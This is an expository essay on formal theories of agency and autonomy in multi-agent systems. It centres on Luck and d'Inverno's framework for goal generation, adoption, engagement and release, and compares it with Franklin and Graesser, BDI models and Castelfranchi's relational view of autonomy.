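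Luck and d'Inverno also consider a case they admit is unlikely, in which Anne incapacitates Bill and puts him by the door to keep out the draught. She could ascribe that goal to him, just as she could to a rolled-up towel, although he never agreed to it. Bill is autonomous in general, but Anne is using him as an object, so knowing what kind of thing has a goal isn't enough to know how it got the goal. Luck and d'Inverno set such cases aside and reserve autonomous adoption for goals that an agent takes on voluntarily.

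Ordinary behaviour can also make a program that chooses its goals look as if it simply obeys. If the file program's helpfulness had a strength of 1,000, indexing would score about 600, and the program would do almost anything its users asked, so they might never see it refuse. Luck and d'Inverno would still have to call its adoption of goals voluntary, because each request would have to outscore the alternatives. A server agent might behave identically without scoring anything.

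### Engagement and chains of use

Luck and d'Inverno also give a formal definition of engagement, the use of something non-autonomous for a goal. A direct engagement consists of a client, a server and a goal, where

client ≠ server, and goal ∈ (client's goals ∩ server's goals).

The symbol ∩ denotes what two sets have in common, so the formula means that the client and the server are different and that both have the goal. The server can't have motivations. The client can be any agent, including another server agent, and there can't be an intermediary between the client and the server for that goal.

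In the earlier example, a person uses a terminal, the terminal uses a program, and the program uses a database. Luck and d'Inverno call such a series of direct engagements an engagement chain. In a longer version, a library user asks a librarian to find the book, and the librarian uses the terminal. The librarian engages the terminal directly, and the program and the database indirectly.

This chain starts with the librarian, even though the user wanted the book. The user didn't engage the librarian, because the librarian is autonomous and could have refused. Tracing the database's goal back along the chain therefore leads only as far as the librarian. To trace it to the user, someone would also need to know that the librarian adopted the goal from the user.

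Luck and d'Inverno say that an agent owns a server agent if it comes before the server agent in every one of these chains that includes the server agent. (Owning a tool in this sense has nothing to do with whether a goal is one's own.) In the library, only one person can use the terminal at a time, so the librarian owns it while she is using it. She doesn't own the database, because a second librarian may be searching it for someone else.

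Owners can safely do things that other users can't. In *Development and Application of a Formal Agent Framework*, d'Inverno and Luck observe that when several agents directly engage the same thing, none of them has complete control over it. If the librarian restarted her terminal, she would interrupt only her own search, but restarting the database might interrupt everyone's.

An agent that keeps track of these relationships can use them to plan. In *Sociological Agents for Effective Social Action*, d'Inverno and Luck call a plan self-sufficient if it involves only the agent itself, neutral objects and server agents that the agent owns. The agent can carry out such a plan without regard to anybody else. If it has no self-sufficient plan, it can look for a "least-fuss" plan, which affects as few other autonomous agents as possible.

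### Cooperation

Like the secretary in the earlier example, the librarian can refuse to help, so she and the user are cooperating. Luck and d'Inverno formally define a cooperation as a goal, the autonomous agent that generated it, and one or more other autonomous agents that adopted it from that agent.

Two agents can have the same goal without either adopting it from the other, as when two neighbours separately report the same broken street lamp. d'Inverno and Luck say that cooperation can't occur unwittingly, because an agent has to recognise the goal in another agent and have motivations that lead it to help. This agrees with the work of Cristiano Castelfranchi, whom they credit with the view that social behaviour arises from individual minds rather than from collective action.

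Whether an agent cooperates can depend on who is asking. Suppose a second library user wants a book while the librarian is busy at her terminal. He could try to persuade her to let him use it, but his search may matter less to her than her own. He could instead ask another librarian, who might ask her to free the terminal. Luck and d'Inverno expect this to work better because refusing a colleague would have a worse effect on her motivations than refusing a library user.

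Their papers disagree about the direction of cooperation. In *Engagement and Cooperation* it is symmetric, so if the librarian cooperates with the user, the user also cooperates with the librarian. In *Development and Application* it runs from the agent that generated the goal to the agent that adopted it, and in *Sociological Agents* it runs the other way. The last version is closest to ordinary English, in which the helper is the one who cooperates. Unlike the symmetric version, both one-way versions record which agent had the goal first.

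d'Inverno and Luck also apply the framework to the Contract Net, a well-known protocol for sharing out work among programs. A program (a "node") that has a task it can't do alone announces it to other nodes, along with the abilities that the task requires. Nodes that have those abilities and are interested can submit bids. The node that made the announcement becomes the manager. It rates the bids and awards the contract to the highest bidder, which adds the task to its goals. The winner may then subcontract parts of the work in the same way.

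Nodes are a harder case for the framework than cups and librarians. A node can decline to bid, so adoption looks voluntary, but the specification doesn't require nodes to have motivations. It defines them as objects that become agents once they are working on a task, and it represents interest only as a list of which nodes are interested in which tasks. A node could be uninterested because of a simple rule, such as never bidding when it already has three jobs waiting. It would then be a server agent, for which adoption is supposed to be obligatory, even though it regularly turned work down.

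Luck and d'Inverno treat the ability to refuse and the possession of motivations as going together. In people they usually do, but in software a refusal may need only an "if" statement. D'Inverno and Luck describe the nodes as cooperating, although their definition restricts cooperation to autonomous agents. They could say that the node's rule is a very simple motivation, but then a great many ordinary programs would count as autonomous. Or they could say that the node isn't really refusing, but they would then need to define refusal as more than just having motivations.

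### Whether choosing from a store is generating

A critic could object that an agent of this kind doesn't generate goals. All of its current goals have to be in its store, and the GenerateGoals operation only adds some of the stored goals to the current list. Luck and d'Inverno describe the process as "retrieving a goal from a repository of known goals", and they specify no operation that adds new goals to the store. The file program can archive, sleep or index, but no change in its motivations would give it the goal of compressing the company's videos.

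The same limit applies to adoption, because the scores cover only goals in the store. If a user asked the file program to translate a document, the program could not adopt that goal, however helpful it was, unless translation were already in the store.

How much this matters depends on what the store contains. A goal is a set of attributes, so the store could in principle include every state of affairs that the agent can describe. Twenty attributes are enough for more than a million different sets. Such a store would hardly restrict the agent, but the rule requires the agent to compare every possible subset of the store, which it couldn't do. Even a store of 300 goals has more subsets than there are atoms in the observable universe. Luck and d'Inverno say that the goals in the store capture "limited and well-defined aspects of the world", which suggests something more like a short list.

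Their best reply is probably that "generating" a goal always meant taking it up because of one's own motivations, not inventing it. In *Engagement and Cooperation*, Luck and d'Inverno describe autonomy as the ability "to make one's own choices, to generate goals", as though the two were much the same. Someone who orders soup from a menu still makes their own choice, even though someone else wrote the menu. Likewise, the file program takes its goals from a fixed store, but it starts archiving without anyone telling it to, while the librarian's terminal does nothing until she uses it.

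They could also let the store grow. The 1996 paper mentions plans for a component that would learn about the environment and communication protocols, but it doesn't mention learning new goals. Some later programs learn which goals are available to them, so the extension is feasible. A growing store would answer the critic more directly than the menu does, but it would require a way to score goals that the designer had never considered.

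The weaker meaning of "generation" conflicts with Luck and d'Inverno's definition of cooperation. They write that adopting a goal and originating one "are related forms of goal generation", because an autonomous agent does either only when its motivations favour it. The file program would then generate the goal of indexing just as it generates the goal of archiving, even though a user thought of the indexing. But in the definition of cooperation, only one agent generates the goal, and for indexing that agent is the user.

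The word sometimes identifies who had the goal first, and sometimes whose motivations explain why an agent has the goal now. With archiving, the file program had the goal first, and its own motivations explain why it has the goal. With indexing, the user had the goal first, but the program's helpfulness explains why the program has it. With the tea in the cup, Anne had the goal first, and her motivations explain it.

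## When an agent becomes a mere object again

In Luck and d'Inverno's framework, a thing without motivations is an agent only while it serves a goal, and it becomes a neutral object again when it loses its last one. Anne's cup, for example, gains the goal of storing her tea when she fills it, and can lose that goal just as easily. Luck and d'Inverno sum this up as "agency is transient". Some things may always be agents, but having the right abilities doesn't guarantee it.

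Luck and d'Inverno wrote in their first papers that agents could revert to being mere objects, but didn't specify the operation. In 1998, they added one operation that releases an agent from all its goals and another that releases it from only some of them.

### Full and partial release

Suppose the cup is holding flowers. The window is open, so the cup is also keeping a pile of loose papers from blowing away. If someone closes the window and takes out the flowers, the cup has nothing left to do and becomes a neutral object. This is full release. In simplified notation, if R is the set of goals to remove, the operation requires

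R = the cup's goals,

which leaves the cup with no goals.

Now suppose that the papers are Anne's and the flowers are Bill's, and that someone closes the window but leaves the flowers alone. The cup stops being Anne's agent and remains Bill's. This is partial release, which requires

R ⊂ the cup's goals,

where ⊂ means that R leaves out at least one of the goals.

Release can also spread along a chain of use. If the librarian gives up her search, her terminal becomes a neutral object because no one else is using it. The search program and database also lose her goal, but if a colleague is still using them from another terminal, they keep the colleague's goal.

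This works only if the librarian's change of mind removes the goal from every machine in the chain. Luck and d'Inverno count something as a server agent only if another agent is engaging it, and engagement requires both of them to have the goal. Suppose the search takes ten minutes and the librarian goes home after one minute. The program keeps looking for the book, but nobody is engaging it, so it shouldn't be a server agent. Yet it still meets their definition of a server agent, because it has no motivations and is pursuing a goal.

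One solution is to delete the goal from the program's set as soon as the librarian loses interest. That is natural for a cup, whose goal was only ever somebody else's purpose, but less natural for the program, because the instruction to find the book still determines what the program does. The other solution is to accept that the program still has the goal although it no longer serves anyone, but then the program hasn't become a mere object again.

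Things that merely serve a goal therefore clearly become mere objects again, but it is unclear whether things whose goals shape their behaviour do. Xbiff, which is still changing its icon in the empty office, is in the same position as the search program.

### When a new user takes over

If Bill wants to drink tea from the cup that Anne is using as a paperweight, he can ask her to release it or simply take it. Luck and d'Inverno give a condition for each. Anne will be willing to release the cup if

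effect on Anne of {B} > effect on Anne of {A},

where A is her goal and B is Bill's. In other words, she has to gain more from Bill having his tea than from keeping her papers in place. Their own example is a friend who is reading a book that someone else wants to borrow. She likes to please the borrower and doesn't need the book now, so she lends it.

Bill has reason to take the cup without permission if

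effect on Bill of {B} > effect on Bill of {A}.

Anne's goal affects Bill because she will be annoyed with him if her papers blow around the office, and her annoyance would normally count against his own motivations. If that matters more to him than the tea, he leaves the cup alone. Luck and d'Inverno admit that a malicious agent might even gain from annoying someone. Their framework allows this, and they expect designers to choose motivations that don't lead to it.

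If Bill does take the cup, he displaces Anne's goal. Luck and d'Inverno describe displacement as equivalent to the cup reverting to an object and then becoming a new agent. The cup might be an object for only the few seconds Bill takes to pick it up and pour.

In the 1995 framework, an agent keeps the same goals throughout its lifetime, so a change of goals produces a new agent. Strictly, this means partial release also replaces one agent with another. When someone closes the window, the agent that held flowers and papers ends and one that only holds flowers begins, even though the cup hasn't moved and Bill may not have noticed anything. Full release differs only in that no new agent replaces the old one.

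### What an observer can know

Neither kind of release changes the cup's attributes or capabilities. When the customer in the café finishes with her lemon tea and leaves, the cup becomes a mere object again, but it looks the same as it did a minute earlier. This makes it hard for the waiter to tell whether anyone is still using the cup, because a half-full cup is evidence only that someone was using it earlier.

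He judges from what he knows, but whether he is right depends on what the customer wants. He can't find that out by examining the cup more closely, so he has to look for her coat or ask someone.

Similarly, a system administrator who finds an unfamiliar program running on an old computer can work out exactly what the program does by reading its code, but she may not be able to tell from the code whether anyone still wants it done.

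The waiter knows what kind of thing a cup is but isn't sure whether anyone is using it. In the draught excluder case, everyone can see that Anne is using Bill, but it is hard to say what kind of thing he now is. Luck and d'Inverno suggest describing him as an autonomous agent in an "obligatory relationship", because Anne has ascribed a goal to him without his agreement.

Suppose the draught stops and Anne no longer needs Bill. The cup would then become a neutral object, but Bill would not, because the full-release operation applies only to server agents and he has motivations. If he also had a goal of his own all along, such as finishing a report, he was an autonomous agent before, during and after Anne's use of him.

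This assumes that he keeps his motivations and goals while he is incapacitated. He clearly does if he is merely tied up. Whether he does when unconscious is less clear, and Luck and d'Inverno don't discuss it. We ordinarily say that a sleeping person still wants to finish a report, which suggests that motivations can survive a period when they don't affect behaviour. A program's motivations might also survive while it isn't running.

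### Whether autonomous agents are permanent

Luck and d'Inverno contrast transient agents, which may revert to objects, with autonomous agents, which they call permanent because their motivations can give them new goals at any time. They suggest regarding an autonomous agent as a non-autonomous agent that is "continually re-instantiated". The factory robot, for example, is a tyre-fitting agent in the morning and a recharging agent at noon, and its motivations link the two.

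This holds as long as there is always a next goal, but the framework does not guarantee one. Suppose every car on the line has its tyres, the robot's battery is full and its motors are cool. None of its motivations then gives it a reason to act. The rule for generating goals allows for this, since the best choice may be to add no goals. If the robot has also dropped its old goals, it has motivations but no goals.

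The papers classify such a robot in three different ways:

| Paper | What the formal definitions require | The idle robot |
|---|---|---|
| *Goal Generation and Adoption* (1995) | An agent has a set of goals, which may be empty | Autonomous agent |
| *Engagement and Cooperation* (1996) | An agent has at least one goal; a neutral object has neither goals nor motivations | Neither an agent nor a neutral object |
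| *Motivated Behaviour* (1998) | An agent has at least one goal; a neutral object has no goals | Neutral object |

The 1995 answer fits the permanence claim best, but it conflicts with the same paper's prose, where a robot without a goal is an object. Under the 1996 answer, the robot is neither an agent nor a neutral object. That paper's description of the world requires every object to be one or the other, so a world that fits the description can't contain the robot.

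Anyone who wants to use a neutral object can ascribe a goal to it without working out whether it would agree. This makes sense for a cup in a cupboard. But if the robot counts as a neutral object whenever it has nothing to do, as the 1998 answer implies, it loses the right to refuse when it is most available. The same would apply to Bill if he were sitting at his desk with no goal in mind. The formal operation doesn't work for the robot or Bill either, because it classes the resulting agent as a server agent, and server agents can't have motivations.

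The permanence claim could rest on a technical feature of the 1998 specification. In Z notation, an operation that changes an autonomous agent must normally result in an autonomous agent. The operation for dropping goals follows this rule, and an autonomous agent must have a goal, so the agent can't drop its last one. Autonomous agents are therefore permanent only because the specification leaves out the case where an agent loses its last goal.

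It also produces some strange behaviour. The file-management program in the earlier illustration pursued one goal at a time, dropping archiving before it took up indexing. Under the 1998 operations, it would have to take up indexing first and briefly have both goals. If it had nothing else worth doing, it would have to keep archiving as its goal, even after archiving had become harmful.

Luck and d'Inverno class a robot with no power supply as an object, which would include an autonomous robot that fails to reach its charging point. Its settings for hunger and self-preservation may still be in its memory, but it is no more autonomous than any other object until it regains power.

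### Repairing the definitions

Giving every idle agent a "null goal" would satisfy the formula, but such a goal presumably doesn't describe anything to achieve, so it can't guide the robot's actions. And if a null goal is enough to make an idle robot an agent, it is hard to see why an unused cup can't have one too. The obvious answer is that the robot has motivations and the cup doesn't, but then the motivations explain why the robot is still an agent, and the null goal isn't needed.

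A more promising repair uses a distinction that researchers who work on goals often draw between *achievement* goals, such as getting the battery to full charge, and *maintenance* goals, such as keeping it above 20 per cent. An agent completes an achievement goal once and can then drop it. A maintenance goal can last indefinitely, even while it requires no action. If the robot always has the goal of keeping its battery above 20 per cent, it is never without a goal.

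This works for the factory robot's hunger, which Luck and d'Inverno define in terms of maintaining power levels, but less well for a motivation such as curiosity, which has no obvious state to maintain. And if the robot always has the goal of keeping its battery charged, hunger is needed mainly to set that goal's priority relative to the others.

The simplest repair is to change the definition of an agent:

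- Neutral object: goals = ∅ and motivations = ∅
- Server agent: goals ≠ ∅ and motivations = ∅
- Autonomous agent: motivations ≠ ∅, with or without goals
- Agent: goals ≠ ∅ or motivations ≠ ∅

Every object now falls into exactly one of the first three classes, and every autonomous agent is still an agent. The idle robot is an autonomous agent, so anyone who wants its help still has to persuade it. The repair also fits d'Inverno and Luck's later description of autonomy as arising from an agent's *ability* to generate its own goals, since an agent can have that ability without using it.

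If the idle robot still counts as an agent, an agent can't be defined simply as something that serves a goal, because the idle robot doesn't serve one. To keep that definition, one could call the robot autonomous but not currently an agent. This would be consistent, but it would break the hierarchy, in which autonomous agents are one kind of agent. It would also group the robot with unused cups, which is the wrong group for anyone deciding whether to ask before using it.

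Under the repaired definitions, an autonomous agent stays autonomous as long as it has motivations. The robot's range of motivations is fixed, so it would stay autonomous until someone rebuilt it or erased its memory. With a flat battery, it would still be autonomous only if its stored settings count as motivations, which the definitions don't specify.

### Franklin and Graesser's alternative

Franklin and Graesser base their definition of an autonomous agent on acting, whether or not the agent acts for somebody. They define it as a system that is in an environment and part of it. The system senses the environment and acts on it over time, pursuing its own agenda, and its actions affect what it will sense later.

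A thermostat meets all of these conditions. It senses the temperature of a room and turns the heating on or off, which changes the temperature it senses next. It does this for years. Its agenda is to keep the temperature within a certain range. Franklin and Graesser put the thermostat at the lowest end of their scale, alongside bacteria, with people at the top. They admit that strange things can happen at the extremes of a definition.

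A payroll program isn't an agent, for two reasons. It doesn't act over time, because it runs once, prints the pay slips and then stops until someone calls it again. Its output also wouldn't normally affect its later input. This second reason is weaker, because many payroll programs record how much each employee has earned so far in the year and read the total back the following month. Only the requirement to act over time excludes these programs.

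Two programs can do the same task even though only one of them is an agent. Franklin and Graesser say that a spell checker that a writer opens from a word processor is typically not an agent, but one that monitors typing and corrects mistakes as they occur might well be. The difference is that the second keeps running and changes the text it will later read.

Franklin and Graesser also allow agency to lapse, but for different reasons. They define agency relative to an environment, so a robot whose only sensors are visual stops being an agent if someone turns out the lights. It still has its motors and program, and it may have an owner who wants it to work, but it can't sense anything. When the lights come back on, it is an agent again. They also mention the sea squirt, an animal that acts during only part of its life. Whether anyone has a use for the robot or the animal doesn't matter in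 either case.

Luck and d'Inverno repeat Petrie's criticism that Franklin and Graesser leave autonomy unexplained even though it is a key part of their definition. The criticism is fair when applied to the phrase "its own agenda", which could mean almost anything. But Franklin had by then made the phrase more specific in *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI* (1997). He says every autonomous agent needs built-in or evolved sources of motivation, which he calls drives. Drives give rise to goals, and goals to subgoals. He pictures them as trees, each with a drive at its root, and the goals at the tips of the branches make up the agent's agenda.

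Franklin's drives play much the same role as Luck and d'Inverno's motivations, and he takes his definition of a goal from them. But he sets a lower standard for having one, because he thinks an agenda can be an agent's own even if a manufacturer put it there. The thermostat's single drive, to keep the temperature within a range, is part of its wiring. For Luck and d'Inverno, a thermostat that only serves its owner's goal would be a server agent with no motivations.

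The two accounts also disagree about tools. Luck and d'Inverno count a rock as an agent while a camper hammers in tent pegs with it. Franklin says that only the person using a hammer, a car or a payroll program acts, and that the tool is just an instrument. For him, most of Luck and d'Inverno's examples of reversion would not be changes of status, because the tools were never agents.

Sleep is a harder case for the requirement to act over time. Sumpy, Franklin and Graesser's example of a software agent, wanders around a Unix file system, compressing some files and backing up others. When the system is busy, one of Sumpy's components puts it to sleep. They don't suggest that it stops being an agent each time, though they treat the payroll program's dormancy as a reason not to call it an agent. The difference is probably that Sumpy goes to sleep as part of its own routine, while the payroll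 program has finished and is waiting for a person. This distinction is reasonable, but it depends on what happens before and after the pause, since an idle program looks much the same in both cases.

### How goals end in the belief-desire-intention model

Luck and d'Inverno give no specific rule for dropping goals that an agent has achieved or can't achieve. Researchers on the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model have paid more attention to this problem, since an agent can fail by giving up too easily or by wasting time on hopeless tasks.

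In *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990), the AI researchers Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque introduced the *persistent goal*. An agent has a persistent goal that p if it wants p to be true later, believes that p isn't true now, and will keep the goal until it believes one of two things:

- p is true, or
- p will never be true.

A librarian with the persistent goal of finding a book would stop looking when she found it or became convinced that the library didn't have it, but she wouldn't stop out of boredom.

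Cohen and Levesque also describe goals that depend on a reason. If the librarian is looking for a book only because a user wants it, she can also stop when she comes to believe that the user no longer wants it. This third condition for stopping resembles the release of a cup, except that it depends on her belief. The cup becomes a mere object again when the user's purpose lapses, even if nothing detects the change, whereas the librarian may keep searching after the user has left, or give up while the user is still waiting.

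Rao and Georgeff compare three strategies for deciding when to abandon a commitment. Suppose their air-traffic system has committed to landing a particular aircraft at 19:00.

- A *blindly committed* system refuses any change in its beliefs or desires that would conflict with the landing.
- A *single-minded* system lets its beliefs change and gives up the landing if, for example, it comes to believe that the wind has made 19:00 impossible.
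- An *open-minded* system also lets its desires change, so it gives up the landing if the airport no longer wants the aircraft to land then.

An open-minded system can follow its users when they change their minds, as long as someone tells it. A single-minded one may carry on with a task that is still possible but no longer wanted.

Dropping a goal is more complicated when several agents share it. Jennings's *Commitments and conventions* studies how agents coordinate through commitments and conventions for monitoring them as circumstances change. If Bill has agreed to help Anne move a table and then decides not to, a sensible convention would require him to tell her before she lifts her end. Luck and d'Inverno's rule lets him drop the goal as soon as this suits his motivations. It doesn't require him to tell anyone, although he might tell Anne to avoid upsetting her.

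Many BDI systems also record each goal's stage in a life cycle. A goal may be waiting to start, active or suspended, and it ends when the system achieves it, fails or gives it up. If the network goes down during a backup, for example, the system can stop working on the backup but keep the goal, then resume when the network returns. Luck and d'Inverno's set of goals doesn't record whether a goal is suspended. A suspended goal looks like any other goal if it stays in the set, and looks as if the system has dropped it if it is taken out.

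None of this is a theory of when something stops being an agent. A BDI system that has completed its last intention still has beliefs and desires, and it can form another intention when something changes. People who use the BDI model treat the system as an agent throughout and regard the end of a goal as a normal part of its operation.

### One idle program under three accounts

Imagine a clean-up program that checks a company's shared disk once a minute. If the disk is more than 90 per cent full, the program compresses old files until there is enough room. It has run for weeks, but the disk has never been more than 40 per cent full, so the program has only checked it. The program follows a fixed rule and has no motivations in Luck and d'Inverno's sense. To apply the BDI model, suppose also that its designer built it with explicit beliefs and desires.

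The program could be idle in three different situations:

| Situation | Luck and d'Inverno | Franklin and Graesser | BDI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is checking the disk, and the administrator wants the disk kept clear | Agent, if her goal is a standing one | Agent | Agent with nothing to do yet |
| It is checking the disk, but nobody cares about the disk any more | Object, if its goal lapses with hers | Agent | Agent, which may drop the goal if it learns of the change |
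| The administrator still wants the disk kept clear, but the operating system has paused the program | Probably an object | Not an agent while paused | Unclear |

In the first situation, Luck and d'Inverno's verdict depends on how we describe the administrator's goal. They say that when someone closes the office window, the cup stops being a paperweight even if it is still sitting on the papers, because there is no longer a breeze to blow them away. By the same reasoning, the program would have no purpose while the disk was 40 per cent full and would become an agent only when the disk filled up. But if the administrator's goal is that the disk should *never* fill up, the program is serving that goal all the time. We could describe Anne's goal in the same way, as never having her papers blow away, and then the cup would still be a paperweight after the window was closed.

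Franklin and Graesser's test for agency doesn't depend on what the administrator wants. The program senses the disk every minute, and whenever it compresses files, it changes what it will sense next. A thermostat may also go for weeks in summer without turning on the heating, and Franklin and Graesser would presumably still count it as an agent.

The accounts differ most clearly in the second situation, where the administrator changes her mind but nothing changes in the computer. Luck and d'Inverno's cup examples imply that the program then becomes an object, although the fixed rule still directs its behaviour, as with the search program in the library. For Franklin and Graesser, her change of mind makes no difference. In the BDI model, it matters only if the program detects this change and follows a strategy that lets it respond; a blindly committed program would keep guarding the unwanted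 disk.

When the operating system pauses the program, the program can't sense or act, so it fails Franklin and Graesser's conditions, as the robot in the dark does. It also isn't doing anything for the administrator, which makes it an object in the way an unused cup is, even if the cup's owner hopes to use it later. Luck and d'Inverno could still say that she ascribes the goal to it. The BDI model allows for suspended goals, but it doesn't specify whether a system that is itself suspended is an agent because its beliefs and desires are stored. They remain in memory, much as the record of a conversation remains after a session with a language model has ended.

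Franklin and Graesser's answer depends heavily on where one draws the boundary of the system. Suppose a scheduler now launches the clean-up program once a minute, and the program makes a single check and shuts down. The disk is cleaned exactly as before. But each run is over in a moment, like a run of the payroll program, so the clean-up program no longer acts over time, although the scheduler and the program together still do. Franklin and Graesser accept that Sumpy can be treated as one agent or several, and say the choice should depend on what is useful.

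If the administrator's successor finds the program and wonders whether to delete it, she can look at the computer to see whether the program is running and what it might do next. But she will have to ask around to learn whether anyone still depends on it.

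## Autonomy as independence from others

Luck and d'Inverno call a program autonomous if it has motivations. Other researchers ask how free it is from other agents, which makes autonomy a relation. On their view, the question "is this drone autonomous?" is incomplete unless it specifies which agents the drone is autonomous from.

*From Automaticity to Autonomy* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2003) describes autonomy with the formula "x is autonomous about μ with respect to y", where x is the system, μ is a goal, and y is another agent. Suppose a dispatcher at a pharmacy enters a customer's address into a delivery drone, and the drone works out its own route. The drone is autonomous about the route with respect to the dispatcher, but not about the destination. If an air-traffic controller can order it to leave the airspace over a hospital, it isn't fully autonomous about the route with respect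 to the controller.

Huber (1999), in *Considerations for Flexible Autonomy within BDI Intelligent Agent Architectures*, defends the relational view by citing dictionaries, which define "autonomous" as not controlled by others. Because this definition refers to others, Huber concludes that an agent's own attributes alone cannot define autonomy. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004), in *Founding Autonomy*, add that an agent can also be independent of others for a particular resource. The drone might rely on a depot for charged batteries but on nobody for its maps.

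### Means, ends and help

Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish three kinds of autonomy:

| Kind | What the system can do | The delivery drone |
|---|---|---|
| Executive autonomy | Choose its means | Yes, it chooses the route |
| Goal autonomy | Choose its ends | No, the dispatcher chooses the address |
| Social autonomy | Achieve its goals without other agents | Only if nobody has to load the parcel or change the battery |

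An agent can have goal autonomy without social autonomy. The customer decided to order the medicine, so she has goal autonomy, but if she can't get to the pharmacy herself, she lacks social autonomy. Luck and colleagues compare their notion of autonomy to goal autonomy. They consider the drone a server agent no matter how well it chooses its route.

Executive autonomy comes in degrees, because a client can specify a task in more or less detail. *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) calls a delegation closed if the client specifies every action, as when the dispatcher gives the drone a list of turns. In open delegation she might specify only the result and leave the plan to the drone. She might also tell it to deliver the parcel when the weather is suitable, so that the drone has to work out what counts as suitable.

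They argue that clients often don't know the local conditions and so need open delegation. The dispatcher can't plan around a crane that went up this morning if she hasn't heard about it. The disadvantage is that an agent that can solve problems and choose between plans is less quick to obey and less likely to produce exactly the solution the client expected.

### Castelfranchi's two filters

In Falcone and Castelfranchi's account, agent B adopts agent A's goal if B has the goal because A has it, and for as long as A has it. *Bounded autonomy* (2007), a blog summary of a book by Rosaria Conte and Castelfranchi, instead defines adoption as lasting for as long as B believes that A wants the goal. A librarian who keeps searching for a book because she doesn't know that the user no longer wants it fits only the second definition.

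An agent that adopted every goal it heard about would have little control over itself. Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, therefore proposes a "double filter" between an autonomous agent and everyone else. It sets three conditions on adoption:

1. Others can't put a goal directly into the agent. They have to work through its beliefs, for example by giving it information.
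2. The agent examines the information before believing it, checking such things as whether it is relevant and credible.
3. The agent adopts the goal only if it expects this to serve goals that it already has.

Castelfranchi also holds that promises and threats can't change an agent's beliefs, a principle he calls Pascal's law. Suppose a customer offers a human courier £50 to believe that a closed bridge is open. He can't do it, however much he wants the money. A photograph of cars crossing the bridge might convince him. The £50 might still persuade him to drive to the bridge and look, because he believes the customer will pay. A promise can therefore change someone's goals, but only by changing what they expect to happen.

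The drone has neither filter, since the dispatcher overwrites the address. A modified drone might have the standing goal of getting medicines to patients. When it receives a message that the patient is staying at her daughter's house, it checks that the message came from the pharmacy, comes to believe it, and adopts the new address because going there will get the medicine to the patient. The original drone would end up at the same house, but if a thief had sent the message, only the modified drone could have rejected it.

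The third condition resembles the scoring rule that Luck and d'Inverno's agents use to decide whether to adopt a request. The first condition goes further than their definition of autonomy, which Huber thinks is too weak. He objects that, under their definition, an agent would still count as autonomous even if an external force completely dominated its motivations.

The file-management program described earlier would be such a case if its users could reset the strengths of its motivations whenever they liked. Huber is right that the formal definition counts this program as autonomous. Castelfranchi's first condition would exclude it if that condition protects motivations as well as goals.

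Huber quantifies the filter by counting the layers between outside influences and an agent's goals, and does the same for its beliefs, intentions and capabilities. A layer is either a procedure that processes incoming information or a representation that such a procedure produces. If the drone's message handler writes an address straight into its goals, there is one layer, the handler. If the handler instead produces a belief, which a planner turns into a goal, there are three layers: the handler, the belief and the planner.

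When outsiders have several routes into an agent, Huber bases the score on the shortest. A maintenance port that let an engineer bypass the planner could bring the drone's score back down to one. A score of zero would mean outsiders had complete control, and an infinite score would mean they had no influence.

An agent can reject something at each layer of reasoning, but Huber's score doesn't measure whether it ever does. A drone with five procedures that accept everything would score higher than a drone with one strict check.

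### Covrigaru and Lindsay's ten properties

In *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991) observe that many people would call a dog, or even a worm, intelligent, but not a chess computer. They think this is because the computer seems to lack autonomy. It has a goal, to win, but it has "a one-track mind" and can never decide to do something else. Unpredictability can't explain the difference between the computer and the dog, because on the standard scientific view the dog's behaviour is deterministic too.

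They conclude that people will see a goal-directed system as autonomous to the degree that it has ten properties. The delivery drone has some of them:

| Property | The delivery drone |
|---|---|
| It selects which top-level goal to work on | No, the dispatcher assigns each delivery |
| It lasts much longer than it takes to achieve a goal | Yes, it flies for years and a delivery takes minutes |
| It can survive in a changing environment | Partly, since it copes with rain but not storms |
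| Some of its goals are homeostatic (maintenance goals) | Yes, it keeps itself level |
| It always has a goal that it hasn't yet achieved | No, it sits in the depot between jobs |
| It responds to its environment by processing information | Yes |
| It has a variety of complex responses, including fluid movement | Partly |
| It attends to some stimuli and ignores others | Yes, it ignores most of what its camera records |
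| No outside agent needs to control any of its functions or decisions fully | No, the dispatcher controls the destination |
| It needs no further programming once it starts | Yes, if it never needs an update |

Covrigaru and Lindsay don't assign weights to the properties, so the table has no total score. They also say autonomy is "in the eye of the beholder". Two people could agree on every row and still disagree about whether to call the drone autonomous.

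They suggest that independence may be the core of the everyday notion of autonomy, but find it hard to define in a deterministic world, where everything influences everything else to some extent. Part of their solution is that other agents can affect an autonomous system only through its senses, so they can teach it but can't change its internals directly. This is close to Castelfranchi's first condition.

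Huber objects that Covrigaru and Lindsay judge an entity's autonomy by its own characteristics and neglect outside forces. The objection holds for most of their list of properties, although the ninth concerns outside control. He also finds it counter-intuitive that they don't care whether a system's goals came from outside.

Covrigaru and Lindsay argue that a system can be autonomous without generating its own goals. Someone who chooses between watching television and going to the cinema makes an autonomous decision, even if both options already existed. Acquiring goals doesn't make a system autonomous, since the Unix operating system acquires one whenever a user starts a new process. Generating goals isn't enough either, since a program could do that at random. In their view, an autonomous system needs several top-level goals, which are not subgoals of anything else, and must be able to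 choose between them. They could therefore call Luck and d'Inverno's agents autonomous even if choosing goals from a store doesn't count as generating them.

Their example of a homeostatic goal shows how little the source of a goal matters to them. A mother asks her son Mark to wash the dishes, and he is finished when the sink is empty. A butler tells a new maid to make sure there are always clean dishes in the cupboards, so her task never ends. The maid's goal is the kind that counts towards autonomy, even though the butler gave it to her. Similarly, the dispatcher could tell the drone to keep a village clinic stocked with insulin. The drone would then decide for itself when to fly and would look much more independent, but its goal would still come from the dispatcher.

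### Barber and Martin's measure

Covrigaru and Lindsay judge a system as a whole. In *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions* (2002), Barber and Martin measure an agent's autonomy separately for each goal. They define it as the degree to which the process of deciding how to pursue the goal is free from intervention by other agents.

Barber and Martin distinguish three ways to intervene. Other agents can change the drone's environment by putting up a crane, influence its beliefs by sending a weather report, or take part in its decisions by telling it to follow the river. Barber and Martin count only the last against its autonomy, because no agent can be free from all intervention. They admit that the categories overlap. An order to follow the river also gives the drone a new belief about what the dispatcher wants, so they classify each intervention by its main effect.

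People who disagree about whether a thermostat is autonomous may be thinking of different goals. It keeps a room within a temperature range without anyone's help, but it doesn't choose the temperature. A drone might likewise choose its route but not its destination.

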